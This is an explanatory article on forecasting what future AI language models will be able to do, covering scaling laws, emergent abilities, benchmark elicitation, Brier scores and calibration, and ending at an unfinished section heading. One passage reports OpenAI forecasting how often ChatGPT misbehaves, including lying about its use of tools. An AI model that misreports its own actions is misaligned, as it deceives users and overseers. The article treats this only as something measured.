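# Forecasting What a Future AI Model Will Be Able to Do, and Judging Whether the Forecast Was Right

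## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Capability forecasting means predicting, before an AI model is trained or released to the public, what it will be able to do. Most of this work concerns large language models, programs that take in text and continue it one small piece at a time. Developers forecast because training is expensive and they want to know what the resulting model will be able to do. Governments and safety researchers forecast because some abilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, require preparation before the model is available.

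### Models, benchmarks and conditions

A developer makes a language model by having a neural network (a large web of adjustable numbers) predict the next piece of text across billions or trillions of examples, and changing the numbers whenever the prediction is poor. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed in this stage. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, and the figure for the models that use the most compute has grown about fivefold a year. In a second stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that a program can confirm are correct. Since early 2025, a larger share of the improvement has come from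 post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so training compute alone is now less useful for forecasting.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GAIA, for example, has 466 assistant-style tasks that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning, and a model's score is the share it gets right. The score depends on the model, but it also depends heavily on how the tester runs the test.

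In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how much models' scores depend on their budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They gave six leading models far larger budgets than testers usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, raising the budget from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points on average. Letting a model submit answers repeatedly, instead of the usual once, added 17.3 points on the same benchmark, though much of that came from runs in which the software told the model whether each answer was right (25.2 points with that feedback, 9.3 without). The effect of a larger budget varies a great deal between tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark whose usual budget is already large,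 nearly doubling it added 0.3 points.

A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work in several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on the same questions. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two levels, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 points when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 when those runs were counted as failures. One scaffold also had a slightly different set of tools, so the comparison is not exact. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this. The paper also cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the SWE-bench Verified coding tasks with little effort put into the set-up and 62.2% with a lot.

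Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Because performance depends on it, the claim that a model can do X can be checked only if it also states the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the compute. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that it needed more attempts or compute. A forecast that a model will *not* be able to do something is therefore much harder to confirm than a forecast that it will.

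### Five things one might forecast

People who forecast "AI progress" may be predicting any of five quantities, and skill at predicting one may not carry over to the others.

The most technical measure is training error, which researchers call loss. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in a text. The loss is the average of −log(*p*) over all those points, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token the model gave a 50% chance contributes 0.69, and one it gave a 5% chance contributes about 3.0. Lower is better. Developers also compute loss on text they have held back from training. Loss is very sensitive to changes in a model's predictions, but the number itself is of little use outside a laboratory. For example, a fall from 2.1 to 2.0 does not show whether the model can now prepare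 a tax return.

A benchmark average for a particular model comes closer to what users care about. Averaging over hundreds of tasks evens out the luck on individual ones, so the average is steadier than the score on any single task. But it also hides which tasks a model fails, and two models that both score 60% may fail on quite different ones.

Forecasters in surveys and tournaments more often predict the frontier score by a date, meaning the best result any model has reached by then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), for example, forecasters estimated the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs for it, that an AI system would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answers were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts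 in earlier tournaments) and 3 among the public. The longest such task was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Forecasters had to guess, at least implicitly, how much developers would spend, when they would release their models and whether anyone would run the test in time, but not which company would set the record.

A forecast can also be about success on a single task, ideally by a single named model. The outcome is then a yes or no rather than an average over many tasks. The blog post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a set of such predictions, two in each of five categories. In each category, one task was something its author thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and the other was a harder task with about a 20% chance. One of the easier tasks was to match an ordinary ten-year-old at Pokémon or a comparably hard video game, using a general-purpose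 scaffold and a model that nobody had fine-tuned for it. The prediction includes these conditions, as it should. Success by any AI system counts for these forecasts, and a forecast about a particular unreleased model would be narrower and harder to make.

The last kind of forecast is about how often a released model misbehaves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour in ChatGPT, including lying about the use of tools. Each forecast is a frequency, such as 10 cases in 100,000, rather than a measure of ability, since a model that can deceive may seldom do it. The frequency depends on what users ask for as much as on the model.

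### Smooth error, abrupt abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the field's founding puzzle: a model's loss can be easy to predict while its success on a single task is not. As developers increase a model's size, data and training compute together, its loss falls along a power law, which appears as a straight line over several orders of magnitude when both axes are logarithmic. Particular abilities do not follow this pattern. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. A 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing earns 25%, versions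 of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

The two facts are compatible because any one task is a tiny slice of everything a model might write, so performance on it can change quickly while performance on the whole changes slowly. Ganguli and colleagues compare a single task to daily weather, which is less predictable than a seasonal average. These curves also have few points. GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% spans a more than thirteenfold increase in size, with no model in between.

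The scoring rule may account for some of the jump. Suppose a sum has a three-digit answer, the grader accepts only a fully correct one, and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 0.20 to 0.43 to 0.93, the score rises from 0.8% to 8% to 80%. These probabilities are invented to match GPT-3's results, but they show how fairly steady improvement on each digit can look like a sudden jump in the score.

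The argument has moved on since 2022. Many readers took these jumps, which became known as "emergent abilities", as evidence that forecasting was hopeless. Later work, reviewed in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), found that abilities track a model's loss better than its size, and often appear once the loss falls below some threshold. All-or-nothing scoring, which other researchers blamed for the jumps, cannot fully explain them, because *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports abilities that arise sharply even on a continuous measure, the probability the model gives to the correct token. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted when an ability would appear in individual training runs, though only in small models and for abilities whose internal precursors were already known.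 Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are in large models.

### Probabilities, intervals and calibration

Because so much is uncertain, a useful forecast usually gives probabilities rather than a bare "yes" or a single number. For a yes/no question, the forecaster states the probability of "yes". For a quantity, such as a benchmark score or a date, the forecaster spreads probability over the possible values and usually reports two summaries, the median and a 90% interval. The outcome is equally likely to fall above or below the median. The 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, leaving a 5% chance that the outcome falls below it and a 5% chance that it falls above.

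"Median" can also mean the middle answer in a group of survey responses, which causes confusion. When the Forecasting Research Institute writes that the median expert gives a 50% probability that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks by 2030, "median" refers to the person in the middle of the group, and the 50% describes that person's own uncertainty. The 80% success rate in the same question is a property of the AI system. The spread of answers across a group is also different from a 90% interval, because a hundred experts could agree on a median and each be very unsure of it.

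Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 80% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster assigns an 80% probability occur, and about 90% of the forecaster's 90% intervals contain the true value. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, since one miss proves very little. It is even harder for AI forecasts because they tend to fail together. A single unexpectedly strong model can push ten benchmark scores above their forecast intervals in the same week, and those misses are closer to one independent error than to ten.

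Calibration is also not enough by itself. Someone who knows that 30% of the questions in a tournament usually come out "yes" can answer 30% every time and be well calibrated without indicating which questions are more likely to come out "yes".

### The Brier score

The usual score for yes/no forecasts rewards both calibration and the willingness to move away from the average. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all *N* questions:

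Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *outcome*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who forecasts 0.5 for every event scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a natural baseline to beat.

Take ten questions of which eight come out "yes". Saying 0.8 to all ten earns (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. Saying 0.95 to all ten looks bolder and does better on the eight, but the two misses cost 0.9025 each and the average rises to about 0.18. Overconfidence loses here for a general reason. If the true probability of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

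*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the second term on the right, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. As *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) explains, such a rule gives forecasters a reason to report their honest probabilities.

The term *q*(1 − *q*) also makes Brier scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for a near-certainty, so a mediocre forecaster on easy questions can beat an excellent one on hard questions. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives 0.108 as the score of its community's combined forecast on questions that resolved in 2021. That score is hard to judge without another forecaster's score on the same questions. Brier scores can also be on different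 scales. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes an older version that adds the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles the score, so a 70% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.18 there and 0.09 by the formula above.

Forecasts of quantities need other measures. For a benchmark score, analysts can measure the distance in percentage points between the median forecast and the result, and count how often the result falls inside the forecast interval. For rare misbehaviour, a ratio makes more sense. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, OpenAI counts predictions of 15 and 6.67 as equally wrong because each is off by a factor of 1.5.

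### Live forecasts and backtests

A live forecast goes on record before the outcome exists. For example, the AI Futures Project's survey *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* let anyone predict year-end benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers to the previous year's survey. The drawback of live forecasts is that it can take months or years to learn the outcome.

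A backtest avoids the wait by testing a forecasting method on past data. The researcher withholds the later data, uses the method to predict them, and compares the predictions with the actual results. For example, one might fit a curve to the performance of models released before 2025 and check how well it predicts the performance of later models. A backtest is quick and can be repeated many times, but the researcher already knows the results and may try several curves and keep the one that works.

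When the forecaster is itself a language model, the answer can also leak. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes: a search tool may return reports written after the event, and a newer model may have the event in its training data. In either case the test measures recall rather than forecasting. The choice of questions can leak the answer more subtly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a question asked in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if a backtest run in 2025 includes the question as already resolved, the forecaster can infer that she died before then.

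Some studies combine advance and retrospective predictions. OpenAI registered its predictions for GPT-5.4 Thinking in advance but made those for earlier models in the series retrospectively, so the GPT-5.4 Thinking predictions deserve more weight.

A forecast can be scored only after someone has decided what happened. Resolution criteria are the written rules for that decision, and they state which outcome resolves a question as "yes", "no" or a given number. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because forecasters who read the same words differently are in effect answering different questions, and one of them will get a bad score without having made a bad forecast. Metaculus does not score a question when the rules give no answer. It calls the question ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it if the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them or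 rested on an assumption that failed.

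## Can developers predict a large model from smaller ones?

Loss falls regularly as training grows, so developers can train a series of much smaller models and extend the trend to predict a large model's loss before paying to train it. Predicting test scores from that loss is harder, and has worked only for some tasks and under some conditions.

### Fitting a curve to small models

The developer begins by training several small models with the architecture, data and procedure planned for the large one. Each model's final loss gives one point on a graph of loss against training compute. The developer then finds the curve that passes closest to the points, commonly one of the form

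*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the training compute, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants the developer fits to the points. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant *c* is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited compute because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A fitted formula like this is called a scaling law. To forecast the large model's loss, the developer substitutes that model's compute budget for *C*.

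Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 1.7, *b* is −0.05 and the largest of the small models reaches a loss of 2.5. More compute can reduce only the 0.8 above *c*. Ten thousand times as much compute multiplies that part by about 0.63, which brings it down to 0.5 and gives a predicted loss of 2.2.

To get from loss to a task score, the developer fits a second curve to the small models' scores. It is usually S-shaped, because scores start near the guessing level and cannot exceed 100%:

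*S*(*L*) = *g* + *h* / (1 + exp(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

*S* is the score, *g* is the score from guessing, and *h* is the difference between *g* and the highest attainable score. *L*₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between those two, *k* sets how steep the curve is, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. An error in the predicted loss matters most where the curve is steep. If *h* is 75 points and *k* is 10, an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the score by almost 4 points at the midpoint and hardly at all near either end. If every small model still scores at the guessing level, the developer can't tell at what loss the score will start to rise.

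### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

The best-known public use of the method is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula for *L*(*C*) to models trained with the same methods as GPT-4 and at most 1/10,000 of its compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without partial results from that run. It measured loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate, but OpenAI shows the match only on a graph and gives no figure for the error.

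OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For a set *P* of problems it used the formula

−(average over *P* of log(pass rate)) = *αC*⁻ᵏ

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and *α* and *k* are positive constants (this *k* is unrelated to the steepness above). The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula works only for problems that every model in the series solves at least once in many attempts. OpenAI therefore left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4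 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

The forecast succeeded, but it covered only part of GPT-4's coding ability. It predicted an average of logarithms, which gives hard problems more weight than an ordinary average does. For example, pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 0.3. So the forecast did not directly predict GPT-4's HumanEval score of 67%. It also left out the hardest problems, which matters more. The method has to exclude tasks that no small model can do at all, and those are the tasks that someone worried about dangerous abilities most wants to know about. OpenAI also doesn't describe any such forecast for the professional exams that drew the most attention, such as a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored in about the top 10% of test takers.

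OpenAI's report gives the hindsight neglect task as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Accuracy had fallen as earlier models grew, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

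### Are sudden abilities an effect of the scoring?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concludes that developers cannot predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If this is right, the second curve in the developer's method would fail for abilities that smaller models lack.

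In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. The three-digit sums described earlier show the effect on a small scale, and it grows with the length of the answer. If a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, the chance that it gets all of a ten-token answer right is *p*¹⁰.

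| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 increases success on a ten-token answer from 11% to 60%. At 0.50, the model gets half the tokens right, yet it would most likely score zero on a test of 200 such questions. A researcher who looked only at that test would conclude that the model had no ability. Taking logarithms removes the curvature, since log(*p*¹⁰) is ten times log(*p*), which is one reason to forecast the logarithm of a pass rate, as OpenAI did.

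When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to make an answer right, the jump became a steady improvement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that this measure rewards answers that look right over answers that are nearly right. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so an answer of 2724 is wrong by only one token but off by 7,000. The steady curve is still useful to a forecaster, but only if it can be reliably converted back into the share of correct sums. The conversion is easy in the table because the tokens are independent, but real mistakes tend to occur together, since one wrong step in a calculation causes errors in the steps after it.

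In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give a different kind of evidence against the metric explanation. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same English and Chinese corpus and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size. On eight of the datasets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems. On these, scores stayed near the guessing level until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

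Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, but the threshold remained. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but this does not necessarily mean the answers got better. A model that stops putting most of its probability on one wrong option improves its Brier score even if it doesn't choose the right option more often.

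A finer measure can thus reveal steady progress on some tasks, but on others it shows no progress below the threshold, so the small models give developers no trend to extend. The value of 2.2 is specific to one corpus, one way of splitting text into tokens and one architecture, so other developers can't reuse it.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though the model only has to prefer one of a few given options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain the difficulty in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five families of models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and followed the calculation of the score step by step.

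The calculation starts from the probability the model assigns to the correct option as a continuation of the text. The tester then rescales the probabilities of all the listed options to add up to 1, and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share. Unlike the initial probability, the rescaled probability and the mark also depend on the wrong options.

Suppose a model gives the correct option of four a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, because each wrong option then has 0.2, but incorrectly if all of it falls on one wrong option. A larger model can therefore give the correct option a higher probability than a smaller model does and still get the question wrong. For example, the correct option might rise from 0.30 to 0.40 while one wrong option rises from 0.20 to 0.45.

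Schaeffer and colleagues computed, for each question, how closely the results of a family of models correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a test of school science, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the logarithm of the correct option's probability. Rescaling that probability among the listed options reduced the share to 40%, and marking answers right or wrong reduced it further. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy did not restore the lost correlation. This limits the remedy suggested in the 2023 paper, because a continuous measure helps little if it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

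Shifts in probability from one wrong option to another need not cancel out over hundreds of questions, because they change the mark only when one of those options is close in probability to the correct one. To predict accuracy, a developer would need to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which offers some hope of making such forecasts. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

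### How many tasks follow a curve?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to interpret, or showed no trend.

Small differences in the set-up also changed the result. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and found that the groups' results followed different trends on three of them. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one group's scores rose and fell while the other's followed a clean curve. Among other differences, the groups had given the models different numbers of answer options. On CoQA, a question-answering task, measuring loss on web text instead of computer code changed which of two training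 corpora looked better.

Researchers at Apple reached a more hopeful conclusion a few months later. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the intermediate step of predicting loss and fitted task accuracy directly to compute:

−log(*Q*) = *A*/*C*ᵅ

*Q* is the share of correct answers, and *A* and *α* are positive constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled *Q* so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. If *α* were 0.3, a value chosen here for illustration, a model that gets 50% right would get about 68% right with 6.7 times the compute. The ten-token example gives some reason to expect a formula like this, because −log(success) in that example is ten times the average loss per token. Krajewski and colleagues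 present the formula as a pattern in the data and do not explain why it holds.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the direct formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, with 0.5 on the science questions of SciQ and 5.6 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by 1.5 points on average. Two versions of the older method, which predicts loss first and then the score from the loss, missed by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the loss prediction that grow in the second step. A more flexible direct formula fitted the small models more closely but predicted the large ones slightly worse,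 with an average error of 2.0 points, so a close fit to past results is weak evidence that a forecast will be good.

These results are compatible with the 39%. The Apple team used one training recipe, one mixture of data and twelve popular benchmarks, and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above guessing. Like OpenAI, which excluded its 15 hardest problems, they left out the region where a small model shows almost no ability. When they trained on general web text instead, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance, so they could not fit the formula to those scores. They also extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7 in training compute, which is little more than a year's growth at the recent pace.

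A forecast based on compute alone can also fail if the developer changes the data between the small models and the large one. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture and text sources, but mixed the sources in different proportions. With equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning, which led the researchers to conclude that compute alone cannot determine a task score. They proposed weighting the loss so that tokens that matter for a particular ability count for more. Using 550 sample texts and more than 50 published models, they found that the weighted loss tracked scores on six benchmarks much better than the plain average did.

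### Do small experiments transfer?

The first curve, from compute to loss, can also be unreliable when the small models are very small. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the two most influential studies of scaling contradicted each other. The 2020 study concluded that developers should increase a model's size much faster than its training data, which led them to train early language models on too little data. The 2022 study found that size and data should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method that mostly affect small models.

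Lourie and colleagues at Meta and New York University tested whether small experiments can be trusted. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. The accuracy of the predictions depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how large each adjustment to the model should be. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, a law appeared but predicted the larger model poorly, and with 256 it was accurate.

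Small models need this much searching because few combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But small runs take little compute. If training data grows in proportion to model size, one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters.

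So some past failures to extrapolate may have come from poor tuning rather than irregularity in the models. But careful tuning does not make long extrapolations reliable. When Lourie and colleagues refitted the law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther away, because the estimates of the irreducible loss *c* varied widely. Near the data, the other constants compensate for a slightly wrong *c*, but far away *c* makes up most of the prediction.

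Lourie and colleagues compared two language model designs, one that rescales the model's internal signals before each processing step and one that rescales them after. When they let each design have its own *c*, the curve for rescaling afterwards eventually overtook the other, at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they required both designs to share one *c*, rescaling beforehand stayed ahead. The same runs therefore supported opposite forecasts for very large models, depending on whether the designs shared *c*. They chose rescaling beforehand because it was easier to tune and performed better at sizes close to those they had tested.

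The study also forecasts only loss. Two models with equal loss have roughly equal ability if they were trained on the same data, but not necessarily if the data differ. Small experiments are therefore better for predicting which design will learn more efficiently than for predicting what the finished model will be able to do.

### Forecasting from early in the same run

A developer can also wait until the large run has started and extrapolate from its first part. This gives less warning, but the data come from the model being forecast. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) takes this approach and addresses the problem that test scores carry little information early in training.

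The researchers give the model a worked solution written by an expert and check, token by token, how well its predictions match the expert's text. One proxy metric is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely. Other metrics give more weight to rare tokens, or to places where the model's predictions are uncertain. The method relies on the fact that a model unable to solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones.

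To test the method, they used saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, from the first 80,000 steps of its training. From these they predicted its scores at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. Averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the typical error (root mean squared error, which penalises large misses) was 2.4 percentage points for predictions from the proxies, 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute. The proxies were more accurate than loss on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, with an error of 0.3 points against 9.4, but less accurate on the easier part of ARC, with an error of 4.9 points against 0.1.

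The 18-fold range isn't directly comparable to Apple's 6.7-fold range, because Krajewski and colleagues predicted larger models from smaller ones, while the 18-fold forecast follows a single model through its own training. The proxy researchers leave open whether their curves hold across model sizes, but they did use small models to choose training data. They trained models of 4 million to 90 million parameters on 25 candidate corpora and predicted, with more than 85% accuracy, which of two corpora would give a better billion-parameter model. This took about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Choosing the better of two corpora is easier than predicting a score, and it may be all a developer needs.

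Howe (2026) forecasts when an ability will appear rather than how high a score will be. The ability is induction, which means that when a sequence of tokens occurs for a second time, the model predicts what followed it the first time. Before a model acquires induction, it usually forms an internal component that keeps track of the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random starting points. The formation of this component gave a median of 975 steps' notice, about 15% of the training, and its timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired induction. A rule based on training loss predicted the order equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice, so in practice it detected induction as it appeared.

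Howe then fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new runs. The ability had to appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the component formed. It did in 10 of 10 runs of a wider model, and in 9 of 10 runs trained on a different artificial language.

Two parts of the method failed and had to change. One was the definition of when an ability appears. Howe first set this at the point where the model reached half of its own highest performance in the run. The definition had already caused trouble in earlier experiments, and it failed again on a series of published models because of one outlying measurement late in training. Suppose a model levels off at 8, so that the ability counts as appearing when its curve passes 4. A single outlying reading of 18 raises that threshold to 9, and the model now appears to acquire the ability only at that reading. A correct forecast would then be judged wrong,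 even though neither the forecast nor the model has changed. Howe replaced the definition with a fixed threshold that a model must pass in two consecutive tests.

The rule that the ability appears a fixed number of steps after the component forms also failed. Halving either the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or the amount of text processed per step more than doubled the delay. In all these runs, Howe found that the component formed after about 84% of the steps needed for the ability to appear. Howe therefore predicted that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the component formed. This held in all five new runs at a learning rate Howe had not tried before.

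The alarm can also go off for a model that never develops the ability. Howe trained ten models that could not learn induction, using an artificial language in which the early component is useful for other reasons. All ten set off the alarm. The false alarms disappeared when the test also required a sign of the ability in the model's behaviour. For most abilities that worry safety researchers, nobody knows of an early component to watch. A developer with one large run also can't repeat it thirty times, or train versions that are blocked from learning the ability, to see how often the alarm is wrong.

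### What later training does to the forecast

In the scaling laws above, *C* stands for the compute used in the first training stage. Later stages were a smaller problem for forecasters in 2023, when OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after post-training. Post-training now matters more. It includes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful outputs. A curve fitted to the loss on ordinary text leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which is not meant to lower that loss. That effect also depends on which tasks the model practises, how long it practises them, and how reliable the rewards are.

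Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured how much this matters by estimating how high models can score after post-training for a given amount of pre-training compute. They used results from about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that should lie above 98% of the models at each level of compute. They then checked whether the same share of models released in the following months stayed below it.

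On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. These four tested broad knowledge, graduate-level science and several kinds of reasoning. On hard mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising, so newer models did better than the forecast based on earlier models with the same first-stage compute. The boundary also moved on a test of following instructions, but less.

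A comparison of models before and after post-training supports the same conclusion. Before post-training, the models were already close to the boundary on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following. A forecast based only on pretrained models is therefore most likely to be too low for the skills that post-training improves most.

The stability on the other four benchmarks is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues tested the boundary only at levels of compute that the earlier models had already covered, so they predicted newer models rather than larger ones. A boundary that ignored compute had an average coverage error of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped one. Zhang and colleagues also note that a new kind of training recipe could raise the whole boundary.

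Shorter-range forecasts of later training can be quite precise. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicted the result of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. Its method learned from more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on one 7-billion-parameter model. On 370 runs held back for testing, 95.1% of predictions fell within 3 percentage points of the true score. The method helps developers avoid spending money on poor runs, but it needs hundreds of earlier runs on the same model.

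The proxy-metric researchers also followed the post-training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of their model trained to reason at length. They extrapolated the proxy to nearly twice the training compute, with an average error of 3.8% of its range. They did not extrapolate the test score, although it rose with the proxy. None of these studies predicts the result of a large reinforcement-learning run from smaller ones. Krajewski and colleagues say their formula does not cover later training, and that covering it may require extra variables.

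### What outsiders lack

All of these methods use information that developers usually keep private. To fit *L*(*C*), a forecaster needs the compute and loss of each model in a family trained by the same recipe. To connect loss to scores, the forecaster must also know whether the large model will use the same data. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute, data or architecture, so no outsider could have repeated its forecast, even after the release.

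Forecasting from early in a training run requires saved copies of the unfinished model. The proxy-metric researchers chose OLMo because its developer publishes such copies for both training stages, which few others do. Their method also needs the probability the model gives to each token, though the expert solutions can come from people or from a closed model. Published copies are not enough to test Howe's method. The five series of Pythia models that Howe examined shared the settings that govern timing and all acquired induction at about the same point, so Howe could not use them to test whether a forecast can tell one run from another.

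Developers have the greatest advantage over outsiders when they predict the loss from the first stage of training, or performance on tasks their small models can already partly do. The advantage is smaller for an ability that none of the small models shows, and for a model whose later training will follow a new recipe. Outsiders have to rely on test scores from released models, and those models differ in data, design and post-training all at once.

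## Can outsiders predict the next model from published scores?

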